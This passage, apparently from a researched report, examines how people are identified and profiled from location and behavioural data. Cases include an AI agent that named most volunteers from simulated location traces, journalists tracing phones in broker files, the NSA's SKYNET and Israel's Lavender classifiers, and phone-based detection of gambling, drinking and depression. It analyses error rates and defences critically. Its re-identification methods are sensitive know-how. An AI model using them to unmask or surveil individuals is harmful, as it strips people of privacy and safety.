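- Of the 25 people it was possible to name, the agent named 18 correctly. It found the right household for 2 more, which gave away at least their surnames, and stopped without an answer for 5.
- It found the right household for both people whom a searcher could narrow down only that far.
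- Of the 16 people it was not possible to identify, the agent correctly stopped for 14. It gave 1 a wrong name and placed 1 in the wrong household after getting the house number wrong.

The agent put forward 19 names and 18 were right, a precision of 95%. With so few names, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. The agent correctly named 72% of the people it was possible to name and 42% of all participants. In two of the five cases where the agent stopped too early, it had found the right person but judged the evidence too weak.

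An attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes. Including failed attempts, each correct name cost a little over $5. The computer ran four attempts at a time and finished all 43 within a day.

### How much of the gain comes from the agent

The agent named 42% of all participants, and Krumm's method named 5%. Among participants it was possible to find, the agent named 72% and Krumm's method about 16%. The improvement is large on either measure, but Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, which are percentages of different groups.

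The agent's success may be partly due to how much information about the participants was already public. A public residential register listed 19 of the 43 participants, and other websites gave the names and home addresses of 17. A simple program with access to the same sources might also have named many of them. Thees and colleagues did not test one or measure how long human investigators would take. They think a person would probably need longer than the agent, which seems likely.

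The simulation could have made the task easier or harder than it would be with real traces. Each simulated trace centred on a correct address and followed a regular routine, with no night shifts or weeks at a partner's flat. Real position errors may be larger and lead to the wrong house. But the simulated leisure stops were fictitious, whereas a real trace might show weekly visits to a sports club that publishes its team lists.

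The building register is particularly useful for deciding when to stop, and in a country without one the agent would have to rely on rougher clues. Many participants also had professional information online, with 33 on a company website and 32 on LinkedIn. The researchers ran each case only once, so nobody knows how often a second attempt would give a different answer. The results also depend on the safety filters of the model version they used, and another model might refuse the task.

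Precision would probably be lower in a population where fewer people can be named. In this sample, 58% of people could be. If only 10% of the phones in a broker's file belonged to such people, and the agent kept its 72% recall and its rate of one wrong name for every 16 people it should not have named, precision would drop to about 56%. This estimate rests on a single error, so it is very uncertain, but it is a reason not to expect 95% precision everywhere.

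### What journalists found in brokers' files

The reporters Thompson and Warzel (2019), in *Twelve Million Phones, One Dataset, Zero Privacy*, described a commercial data file that the New York Times had obtained, with more than 50 billion location pings from more than 12 million American phones. The file covered several months of 2016 and 2017 and came from anonymous sources who were worried about abuse, according to IAPP's *Smartphone tracking investigation results in sense of alarm*.

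According to the blog post *You are being tracked* (2019), the reporters found a Microsoft engineer who had visited Amazon's campus and later worked there. They also tracked a senior Defense Department official and his wife through the Women's March in Washington. With help from public information, they needed only minutes to find the phone of someone in President Trump's entourage, which let them track the president, according to the Benton Institute's *How to Track President Trump*.

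In July 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published a similar investigation. A broker had given them a free sample with 3.6 billion location points from Germany, and they used it to trace people who worked for the military and the intelligence services.

These investigations prove that people can be named from the data brokers sell. They can't show how often this works, because reporters choose promising targets and write about the ones they identify. At the Swiss study's prices, running an agent on all 12 million phones in the Times file would cost about $27 million, but a stalker or a foreign intelligence service targeting a few phones would pay almost nothing.

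In July 2021 The Pillar, an American newsletter about the Catholic Church, reported that Grindr, a gay dating app, was regularly used on a phone belonging to the general secretary of the US bishops' conference, and that the phone had been located at gay bars. He resigned shortly before the article appeared. The newsletter had obtained commercial app data without names and looked for a phone that kept appearing at places where he lived and worked. It used matching and already knew whom it was looking for, so it needed no directory. His resignation suggests that the newsletter had the right phone, but it doesn't confirm what he did at each place the phone was located.

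Sellers often describe location data as anonymous. Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, used "de-identified" app data from Shenzhen, supplied by a company, that included the coordinates of people's homes and workplaces. For 71% of people, the neighbourhood they visited most in their trace was the one recorded as their home, compared with 0.2% when the researchers shuffled the records at random. US regulators have taken action against several location brokers, and European law treats a trace as personal data if someone is reasonably likely to be able to identify its owner.

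### Deleting, blurring and adding noise

Krumm also tested how much he had to alter his drivers' data before the attack stopped finding home addresses. On the unaltered data, it found up to 22 of the 172. Deleting every point near the home stopped the attack completely only when the deleted area had a radius of two kilometres. Rounding each position to a grid with five-kilometre spacing also stopped it completely. When he added random noise with a standard deviation of five kilometres, three of the four rules still found one correct address.

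Protecting every driver is a strict standard, and Krumm warned that the exact distances would differ for other data. Deleting the area around the home does the least harm to a traffic study, since it keeps the data on main roads. But it hides only the home, and the rest of the trace can still be used for matching.

Random noise hides a phone's location poorly because people keep going back to the same places, so an observer can average out much of the noise by collecting pings over time. If each ping from a house is off by about a kilometre in a random direction, the average of 100 such pings is off by only about 100 metres.

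Rounding avoids this problem, since every visit to the house produces the same rounded point. It should work quite well against lookup. The Swiss agent needs a specific building, so its own rules would probably make it stop if the trace placed the home only within a square kilometre of a city. Nobody has tested this, and an agent that kept searching might start from the employer's staff page instead.

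Rounding protects much less against matching. In the data of Pyrgelis and colleagues, four points still singled out 92% of users when positions were accurate only to a kilometre. With squares 25 kilometres wide, ten points singled out 64%. The share fell to 1% only when squares were 125 kilometres wide and times were accurate to the hour, which is too coarse for planning a bus route.

Some publishers of location data remove the code that links one person's trips. Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, showed that an observer can often still work out which trips belong to the same person. Their method looks for trips that start where another ended, trips that share a home location, and trips to places that few other people visit. They tested it on trips by volunteers in Berlin and on a well-known Microsoft collection,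 and found a significant risk for many users, especially those who often went to unusual places. Cutting 100 to 300 metres off both ends of every trip, as fitness apps do to hide people's homes, did not reliably protect users.

Publishing only totals, such as the number of phones near each tower every half hour, can still expose individual traces. In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Tu and colleagues (2017) reconstructed traces from such totals with 73% accuracy. To their surprise, accuracy rose to 82% when the totals covered three hours instead of half an hour. The reconstructed traces have no names, so an observer would still need lookup or matching to find out whose they are.

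### A Japanese dataset and formal guarantees

YJMob100K is a dataset of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan. To hide where and when the data was collected, its publishers placed everyone on an unlabelled grid and numbered the days from 0 to 74. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) recovered both the location and the dates.

The researchers identified the city by comparing the crowding in each part of the grid with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying every rotation and mirror image. Nagoya fitted almost perfectly. They identified the dates by looking for days when people did not commute. Most were weekends, but five were weekdays, including a Tuesday. Only one stretch of the Japanese calendar between 2015 and 2024 had holidays in those positions. It began on 15 September 2019, and the Tuesday was a holiday for the new emperor's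 enthronement. The quietest day in the data was the day Typhoon Hagibis struck.

With the map and dates restored, two points singled out about 97% of people. Home and work singled out 68%, even though each grid square was 500 metres wide. Adding the person's next most visited place raised that to 91%. Mishra and colleagues did not try to name anyone, for ethical reasons.

They then tested defences that come with a mathematical guarantee. Geo-indistinguishability adds random noise to each position in such a way that nearby places become hard to tell apart. For any two places x₁ and x₂ within a distance r of each other, and any reported position y, it guarantees that

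P(y | x₁) ÷ P(y | x₂) ≤ e^(εr)

A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. Suppose a publisher chooses ε so that the right-hand side is 2 for places a kilometre apart. A report can then be at most twice as likely to come from one house as from another a kilometre away, which protects a single report well. But the guarantee covers each report separately, so after ten reports from the same house the limit is 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. A trace contains hundreds of reports from the same home.

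In the experiment, Nagoya was still the best match when Mishra and colleagues set the noise for a radius of one kilometre. The error in locating people's homes grew only to a limited extent.

They also tried randomised response, which usually replaces the true grid square with a random one. With k squares, it reports the true one with probability

p = e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1)

and every other square with equal probability. The Japanese grid has 40,000 squares. At ε = 6, only about 1% of reports are true, which sounds very private. But for a phone with 1,000 reports from home, the right square would appear about ten times, and hardly any other square would appear more than once. At ε = 2, the right square would probably not appear at all.

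Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Setting ε to 2 or below made people's homes and workplaces much harder to identify, but the data was no longer usable for mapping where the population was. At 6 or above, the data worked well for mapping, but identification was nearly as easy as without protection.

Thees and colleagues urge publishers to rely on formal guarantees instead of hoping that identifying people will take too much work. The Japanese results suggest that such a guarantee has to cover a person's whole trace, and existing methods struggle to provide that without ruining the data. Farzanehfar and colleagues suggest that regulators might ban the uncontrolled release of individual traces, and point to systems that let researchers use such data under strong privacy guarantees. A planner can learn how many people cross a bridge each morning, for example, without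 receiving a copy of anyone's movements.

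## How intelligence agencies infer roles and intentions from phone records

An intelligence agency that knows who owns a phone may still not know what that person does. It may want to find out whether a man who travels between the same two cities every other Sunday is a salesman, a reporter or an al-Qaeda courier, and ideally what he will do next. Very few people are al-Qaeda couriers, and those who are try to look like everyone else. Even a method with a tiny error rate can therefore flag far more innocent people than couriers.

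### From radio traffic to patterns of life

The practice grew out of military traffic analysis, in which analysts who can't read an enemy's messages study who sends them, to whom, when and how often. In both world wars, analysts could identify a headquarters because its radio exchanged messages with many other stations, and a sudden rise in traffic could warn them of an attack. Armies also learned to mislead enemy analysts with fake traffic. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, Allied radio operators in south-east England sent messages for an army group that did not exist.

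Pattern-of-life analysis reconstructs an individual's regular habits and movements from the traces they leave. Analysts first build a baseline, such as where the person's phone spends the night, which numbers it calls and on which days it travels. They then look for associates, for instance by finding phones that repeatedly connect to the same cell tower at the same time as the person's phone, in different towns. They can also flag departures from the baseline, such as a phone that stops connecting to the network just before its owner makes an unusual trip.

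The most detailed public evidence comes from two slide decks about SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Edward Snowden leaked the decks, and the news site The Intercept (2015) published them. One deck, *SKYNET* (2015), roughly outlines a courier's weekly route, as people under surveillance had described it. NSA analysts used such descriptions to ask who had gone from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back in the past month, whom the traveller phoned on arriving, and who else was in the area at the time and left soon afterwards.

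The analysts could then narrow the list to people who often changed handsets or switched off their phones, or who were one or two contacts away from a known suspect. The software also looked for pairs of phones that travelled together.

The NSA's list of behaviour to look for included low use, frequent changes of SIM card and only receiving calls. Most of these signs have innocent explanations. In Pakistan the caller pays, so people with little money often wait for others to ring, and many keep SIM cards from several networks to get cheaper calls.

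An analyst can recognise unusual behaviour only by knowing what is usual, so the programme needed records of everybody. The slides list Pakistan's major phone companies as the source of the call records but do not show how the NSA got them.

### A classifier trained on seven phones

The second deck, from June 2012, describes an experiment in machine learning. According to the copy published by the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, the NSA wanted to start with a handful of couriers' phones and find others that behaved similarly. It searched about 55 million phones that had been in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. (The slides count "selectors", meaning identifiers such as phone numbers. Since some people have several, 55 million selectors probably means fewer than 55 million people.)

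The analysts summarised each phone's records in 80 features, a number given in The Intercept's copy of the deck. The features covered daily habits, social network and travel. One of the simplest was the number of different cell towers a phone had used, which was higher for the couriers than for typical phones. The analysts did not follow chains of calls outward from the known couriers, as they might have in an ordinary investigation.

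Intelligence analysts had only seven phones known to belong to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. To test a method, they trained it on six of the phones and checked how well the seventh scored against ordinary phones, repeating the test so that each of the seven was left out once.

Their first method averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by how close it came to that average. At a setting that missed half of the couriers, it flagged 20% of ordinary phones. A version that used only outgoing activity flagged 43%, hardly better than the 50% that random guessing would flag.

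The second method was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts phones with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as (with invented numbers) whether a phone used more than 50 towers in a month and whether it made fewer than ten calls. The computer chooses the questions that best separate the couriers' phones from the others in the training data. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in that data, especially with so few couriers. A random forest therefore grows many trees, each from a random sample of the training phones, and chooses each question from a random subset of the features. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

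Random forests can learn combinations of traits that an average would hide. Lorry drivers travel a lot and poor people make few calls, but fewer people do both. The first random forest flagged only 0.18% of ordinary phones while missing half of the couriers.

To get more training examples, the analysts searched one NSA unit's intelligence reports for the word "courier". They took the mobile numbers from those reports and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these numbers to the training data cut the false alarm rate to 0.008%.

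### How many innocent phones each rate would flag

The number of innocent phones flagged is the false alarm rate (or false positive rate) multiplied by 55 million. The 55 million include some real couriers, but too few to affect the result.

| Method, set to miss half of the couriers | False alarm rate | Innocent phones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier | 20% | 11,000,000 |
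| Random forest, seven known phones | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The last row is a large improvement on the first, but 4,400 people wrongly flagged is still a lot if couriers are rare. If couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders had 100 phones in Pakistan, the NSA would find 50 of them among 4,450 flagged phones at the best setting, a precision of about 1.1%. With the first random forest, precision would be about 0.05%, or one courier phone for every 2,000 flagged. As Bayes' rule implies, precision depends on how common couriers are. For half of the flags to be correct at the best setting, the country would need to have 8,800 courier phones.

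The 0.008% false alarm rate is a rough estimate. The NSA measured it on about 100,000 ordinary phones and got about eight false alarms. Another sample of the same size could easily have given four or fifteen, which would mean between about 2,200 and 8,250 phones wrongly flagged nationwide. The figure for missed couriers is even less certain because it is based on only seven phones. A setting that finds half of those might find anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths of other couriers.

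The slides also include a less flattering measure, the mean reciprocal rank, which depends on how high each courier's phone came when the computer ranked all the test phones by score. For seven phones with ranks r₁ to r₇, it is

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r₇) ÷ 7

The NSA reported an average of 1/9.9 for the first random forest and 1/14 for the one with extra training data. If these averages cover only the seven phones, every courier ranked below at least one innocent person in a test with 100,000 people, because a single courier in first place would have raised the average to at least 1/7. The extra data would also have made the ranking slightly worse.

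There is no evidence in the slides that the NSA acted against all 4,400 phones, let alone 99,000. It ran the classifier on all 55 million phones and examined those with the highest scores. Of the top 100, 6 were already under surveillance, 46 times the 0.13 expected if it had picked active Pakistani phones at random. Of the top 500, 21 were already under surveillance. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track".

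The 21 matches in the top 500 are weaker evidence than they look. Many phones mentioned in the NSA's reports were probably already under surveillance, and the slides do not make clear whether the analysts removed the phones used for training before counting. A phone under surveillance also does not necessarily belong to a courier. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The analysts had no ground truth for the other 479 phones, so the precision of the list is unknown.

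### The journalist with a courier's habits

One slide names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, gives his number in a US database of suspected terrorists, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera.

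Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received tapes of his messages, which Al Jazeera broadcast. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had known Zaidan for more than a decade and had also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan a first-class reporter.

Zaidan's score makes sense given what the classifier could observe. A reporter covering the Taliban and al-Qaeda travels repeatedly between a few cities and the border region, stays overnight, and arranges meetings with people who are careful about their phones. Zaidan also openly did part of a courier's job by carrying bin Laden's words to an audience. Phone records show journeys and calls but not their purpose, so a reporter and a courier with the same habits can look identical.

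The US government probably suspected Zaidan before SKYNET gave him a score, although many accounts say that an algorithm labelled him a terrorist. The Intercept points out that he already had a watch-list number, which suggests that the government had a file on him. The analysts seem to have treated the match between the score and the file as a success. But his contact with militants for work could explain both, in which case the score would add nothing to the suspicion. The NSA declined to explain either the score or the file.

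The Committee to Protect Journalists warned in *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) that treating such reporting as evidence of terrorism would discourage it. In a 2010 letter found after his death, Bin Laden warned that somebody might be tracking journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan".

### What the statisticians objected to

In 2016 the technology site Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Its main expert was Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who has used statistics to investigate war crimes. He told SC Magazine that the random forest is a good algorithm, but that SKYNET had too little training data, the data was unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate.

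Seven phones can't represent all couriers. The NSA knew about these seven because it had already caught or traced their users, and more careful couriers may behave quite differently. Analysts chose the phones added later partly for their travel patterns, so the classifier may have learned what analysts already found suspicious.

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports that Ball also told Ars Technica the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on its training records. The NSA set aside each courier before testing, so this objection seems to fail for the couriers. The slides don't make clear whether the NSA also set aside the 100,000 ordinary phones. If the model had been trained to treat these phones as innocent, it would rarely have flagged them in the test, and the real number of false alarms among 55 million strangers would be higher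 than 4,400.

### Did the scores direct drone strikes?

No public evidence shows that a SKYNET score alone led to a strike. The other slide deck includes a "human in the loop", who evaluates the travel reports and sets priorities. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". Popular Science reported that US drone strikes had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than the 99,000 false alarms that the first classifier would have produced.

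Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted for the sake of argument that he was on a SKYNET list but dismissed his claims. Zaidan had not alleged that anyone on that list had been the target of a strike, and the judge called his conclusion "mere speculation". The ruling concerned only whether his complaint was plausible enough to proceed, and no court examined how the US government used the scores.

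This is not entirely reassuring. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". According to the complaint, official guidance from 2013 also allowed the government to select targets from metadata alone. The judge let a second journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue with his case after he described five near misses in Syria. Ahl's *D.C. District Court Dismisses Journalist's Drone Lawsuit* reports that the court later dismissed the case because the government invoked the state secrets privilege. When the relevant records are secret, we should expect a lack of public evidence whether or not the scores mattered.

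### Lavender and the ten per cent

A later system, Lavender, appears to have had a much closer connection to killing. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers said Lavender scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned from data about known members. Signs that raised a score included frequently changing phones and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. At its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

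The officers said intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90% were affiliated with the groups. The army then approved wide use of the lists. If the same rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. Those at risk of being wrongly marked reportedly included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a militant's old phone.

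Lavender's reported error rate of 10% is the share of flagged people who were innocent, so it cannot be compared directly with SKYNET's 0.008%, which is the share of innocent people who were flagged. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 wrong flags would be about 0.16% of the people who were not militants, close to the 0.18% rate for SKYNET's first random forest. Even at that rate, 90% of the people Lavender flagged could be militants, because militants made up perhaps 1% or 2% of Gaza's population, while couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders were a tiny fraction of Pakistan's.

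The officers said that a person reviewed each name before a strike, but often for only about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied this account and told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements.

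The military and the officers agree that the system exists but disagree about how much people relied on it. Six consistent accounts deserve some weight, but no outsider has been able to check the 90% and 20-second figures. The ground truth is also doubtful, since the officers complained that the army's definition of a Hamas operative was loose. Their account also shows why "human in the loop" on an NSA slide is limited reassurance, since someone who approves a name in 20 seconds can't correct many of the computer's mistakes.

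### Agencies that buy their data

The NSA had to obtain Pakistan's call records from phone companies, but agencies can now buy similar information. *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, a March 2026 Bloomberg report by Bang and Gallagher, describes how US agencies, including the Defense Department, buy from brokers who repackage information from advertising marketplaces.

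A panel advising Avril Haines, then US Director of National Intelligence, examined such purchases in a report completed in January 2022 and declassified in June 2023. The panel found that intelligence agencies were buying a large amount of commercial data on nearly everyone, some of it so sensitive that agencies could once have obtained it only by targeting a particular person. It warned that buyers could often identify people in supposedly anonymous data, as the journalists who investigated brokers' files also found. It recommended that the agencies catalogue what they were buying, which suggests that they did not fully know.

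Language models could make false alarms cheaper to investigate. In 2012 an analyst would have needed months to look into 4,400 flagged phones. An AI agent in the Swiss experiment on location traces cost $2.24 per attempt, and at that rate 4,400 checks would cost less than $10,000. Phone users in Pakistan would be harder to investigate than volunteers in a country with good public registers, but it seems clear that checks will get cheaper. This could clear innocent people sooner, but it could also tempt an agency to lower its threshold for flagging phones and search through many more people's lives.

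Agencies mostly keep secret how far they have gone in this direction. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the British campaign group Privacy International, concludes that UK agencies are probably using AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify targets. The group worries that agencies will move from investigating known threats to predicting unknown ones, which would require data about far more people.

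Much of this is informed guesswork, as Privacy International acknowledges. The heads of the CIA and MI6 have confirmed more modest uses, such as summarising text and finding important information in large collections. UK freedom of information law does not let people request records from the intelligence agencies, so the group relied on official statements, leaks, procurement requests, and what police forces and foreign agencies do. The report therefore gives no error rates or evidence that any British prediction about an individual was right or wrong. Its legal findings are firmer. National security exemptions release the agencies from many data protection rules, and the group argues that the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main British surveillance law, has serious gaps in its coverage of AI.

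In a report commissioned by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, the British defence think tank RUSI (2020) saw a role for AI in helping analysts sort information, but expected systems that try to predict individual behaviour to be of limited value for assessing threats. Terrorist attacks are so rare that a system has few examples to learn from, and the base rate is even lower than for couriers. Language models reason much better than they did in 2020, but they still have few attacks to learn from.

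### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 a contract dispute brought AI analysis of purchased data into public view. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already supplying them to the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused to allow the models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that the department insisted on "any lawful use" and threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, designate the company a "supply chain risk", and use an emergency production law to force it to drop the restrictions.

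Amodei's argument about surveillance is a version of the mosaic effect. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of any person's life, "automatically and at massive scale". He argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up. (The courts' approach to warrants comes up again with *Chatrie v. United States*.)

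Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, according to DW. That may well be true, and Amodei's statement contains no evidence that the department had used Claude for this or planned to. But a promise to stay within the law offers limited protection when the law permits so much. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) noted that the US had no federal privacy protections or limits on what the government could do with commercially available data.

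Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance applied only to domestic surveillance. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and said that the department and other national security agencies were already using Claude extensively for intelligence analysis and other work. The ban would apparently not have covered a programme like SKYNET, which analysed the phones of people in Pakistan.

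The department went ahead with the supply chain designation, and Anthropic challenged it in court. In August 2026 a judge in Northern California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering what to do next.

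## Inferring illness, low mood and addiction from phone sensors and betting records

Researchers have tried to infer depression, heavy drinking and gambling problems from movement, typing, sleep and betting. These are much less direct clues than a call to a cardiologist or a clinic appointment in a calendar, and the behaviour that goes with each condition varies a lot from person to person. Someone who stays at home for a week may be depressed, or may have flu, a new baby or an essay to finish. But these conditions are far more common than couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders, who are so rare that even a very accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people. An equally accurate classifier for depression would be right about a larger share of the people it flags.

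### Betting records

An online gambling site records every deposit and bet its customers make. To find out which customers have a gambling problem, researchers usually ask them to complete the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). It has nine questions about the past year, covering behaviour such as borrowing money to gamble and chasing losses (betting more to win back lost money). Each answer scores from 0 to 3. A total of 8 or more counts as problem gambling under the usual categories, which are set out in *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Murch, French and Kairouz, 2025).

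In *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System*, Murch and Kairouz (2023) tested whether betting records could predict that score. In September 2019 they recruited 9,145 users of a gambling website run by the province of Quebec, who completed the PGSI and released a year of account data. The researchers calculated 144 variables from each account and trained a random forest, the same kind of classifier that the NSA used on phone records. It identified 81.9% of the people who scored 8 or more and wrongly flagged 27.8% of the rest. When the researchers repeated the test with 11,258 users in February 2022, the figures were 81.9% and 26.1%.

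The most useful variables included how much a person's weekly betting varied and how often they deposited money. Both fit with chasing losses, since someone who has emptied their account has to deposit more to keep betting.

Suppose that 5% of a site's customers are problem gamblers. With the 2019 error rates, precision would be

(0.819 × 0.05) ÷ (0.819 × 0.05 + 0.278 × 0.95) ≈ 0.13

Among 10,000 customers, the system would flag about 410 of the 500 problem gamblers and about 2,640 other people. It would classify about 73% of customers correctly, compared with 95% for a system that flagged nobody.

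The 5% base rate is an assumption, because surveys of gamblers probably overstate the true rate. In the 2025 study by Murch and colleagues, 14 of 107 Canadian online gamblers (13%) scored 8 or more, but the researchers say their sample had more at-risk gamblers than is usual on Canadian gambling sites. At a 13% base rate, precision would be 31%.

Heirene (2026) tested similar methods on sports and race bettors and reported the AUC, which is the probability that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect system gives 1, and the measure does not depend on the base rate. Account data alone gave 0.74 to 0.75, and 30 days of data worked about as well as six months. One of the most predictive variables was age, which the company knows before the customer places a bet, so some of the score is a prior-based guess.

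When Heirene added survey answers, the AUC rose to between 0.76 and 0.85, mainly because the answers included how many gambling accounts people had and how satisfied they were with their gambling. A gambling company cannot see what its customers lose elsewhere, so a bank that sees payments to every gambling site might make more accurate predictions.

Some models of gambling behaviour do work on new populations. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* used data from several operators and countries to predict which customers would ask a site to bar them, and the models worked reasonably well in countries they had not been trained on. But self-exclusion is narrower than problem gambling, because many people with gambling problems never ask to be barred. Frequent past use of spending limits and self-exclusion was also among the main predictors, so the models partly identified people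 who had already sought help.

### Help or marketing

Some jurisdictions, including France, require gambling operators to analyse customers' data for signs of harm, according to Murch and Kairouz. A group of gambling companies has committed to using nine behavioural "Markers of Harm", which McAuliffe, Louderback and colleagues (2022) evaluated. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (2025) explains that companies want to target their protections because measures that apply to everyone either disrupt people who don't need them or are so cautious that many who do never trigger them.

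The same companies make money when customers keep betting. According to *Unmasking Risky Habits*, gambling platforms use "sludges", persuasive tactics that encourage longer and riskier betting, and the industry uses machine learning to support these tactics. Counsellors could use a list of customers who keep making deposits to decide whom to call, but marketing departments could also use it to decide whom to offer a bonus.

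A message about spending limits would do little harm to the 2,640 customers whom the system wrongly flags, but freezing their accounts would harm them a lot.

Murch and colleagues asked their 107 gamblers to judge 36 imaginary detection systems. The systems they found ready for real use had an average recall of about 74% and an average false positive rate of about 31%. Most published systems fall short of that standard, but the Quebec system meets it. Participants also objected to systems that worked better for one age group than another. However, the researchers deliberately left out of the charts how common gambling problems are, so participants could not tell that most of the people flagged might have no problem. They might have demanded a much lower false positive rate if they had known.

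### Detecting a drinking session

*Measurement Properties of Smartphone Approaches to Assess Diet, Alcohol Use* describes a study by Bae and colleagues in which an app ran in the background on the phones of 38 young adults with hazardous drinking habits for 28 days. The app recorded movement, calls, texts and, on Android phones, typing speed, which can drop when alcohol impairs coordination. At 10 each morning, the researchers texted participants to ask what they had drunk the day before. They trained random forests to distinguish periods of no drinking, low-risk drinking and high-risk drinking, and tested them on the 20% of the data they had not used for training.

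This test does not show that the model works on strangers unless the held-back data came from people who were not in the training data. A model could learn that one participant drinks on Thursdays and then correctly predict that participant's drinking on later Thursdays. The study also included only hazardous drinkers, so it could not show how often the method would misclassify a sober person's late night out as a drinking session.

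High accuracy alone would not mean much. Someone who drinks for four hours on four evenings in 28 days is drinking for 16 of 672 hours, so a program that always answered "not drinking" would be right 98% of the time. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* lists the time of day and the day of the week among the features associated with heavy drinking, along with screen use and the frequency of key presses. An observer could guess that a student is drinking late on a Saturday from the time and date alone, so the phone data is useful only if it improves on that guess.

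Predicting a binge several hours ahead seems to depend on different features from detecting drinking that is under way. In *Leveraging Mobile Phone Sensors, Machine Learning, and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, screen use and frequent changes of activity helped with detection, while travel and location helped with prediction. Young adults who travelled more and spent longer in places important to them were more likely to binge later that day. Those who made longer calls were less likely to drink.

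### Why depression might show in a phone's movements

Depression often brings tiredness and a loss of interest in things, so a depressed person may go out less, sleep at odd hours and abandon their routine. Researchers turn these changes into features such as hours spent at home, the number of places visited, and how much bedtimes vary. One common measure of how evenly someone divides their time between places is entropy:

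H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the share of time spent at the first place, p₂ the share at the second, and so on. A student who divides the week equally between four places has an entropy of about 1.39. If the same student spends 90% of the time at home and splits the rest equally between the other three places, the entropy falls to about 0.43.

A study reviewed in *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* linked more time at home and less varied locations to worsening depression, and greater mobility to manic symptoms. These are averages, and nobody can diagnose a person from how little their locations vary. The movements of a night-shift nurse or a retired person with a bad hip would be unusual for a model trained on students.

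### From 57 students to 5,262 app users

In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters. With users' consent, they compared GPS data with depression assessments from MindDoc, an app that asks people about their mood up to three times a day and produces an assessment after two weeks. They studied a group of 57 students on one campus and a group of 5,262 users from across the United States, with a wide range of ages and backgrounds.

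The task was to separate people with at least mild symptoms from people with none. Among the students, GPS data gave an AUC of 0.82. With so few students, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 0.9, which would still be impressive. In the national group, the same procedure gave 0.57, only slightly better than guessing.

| Data used | AUC, 57 students | AUC, 5,262 US users |
|---|---|---|
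| GPS movement | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Step counts | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Demographics | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| All of these | 0.72 | 0.60 |

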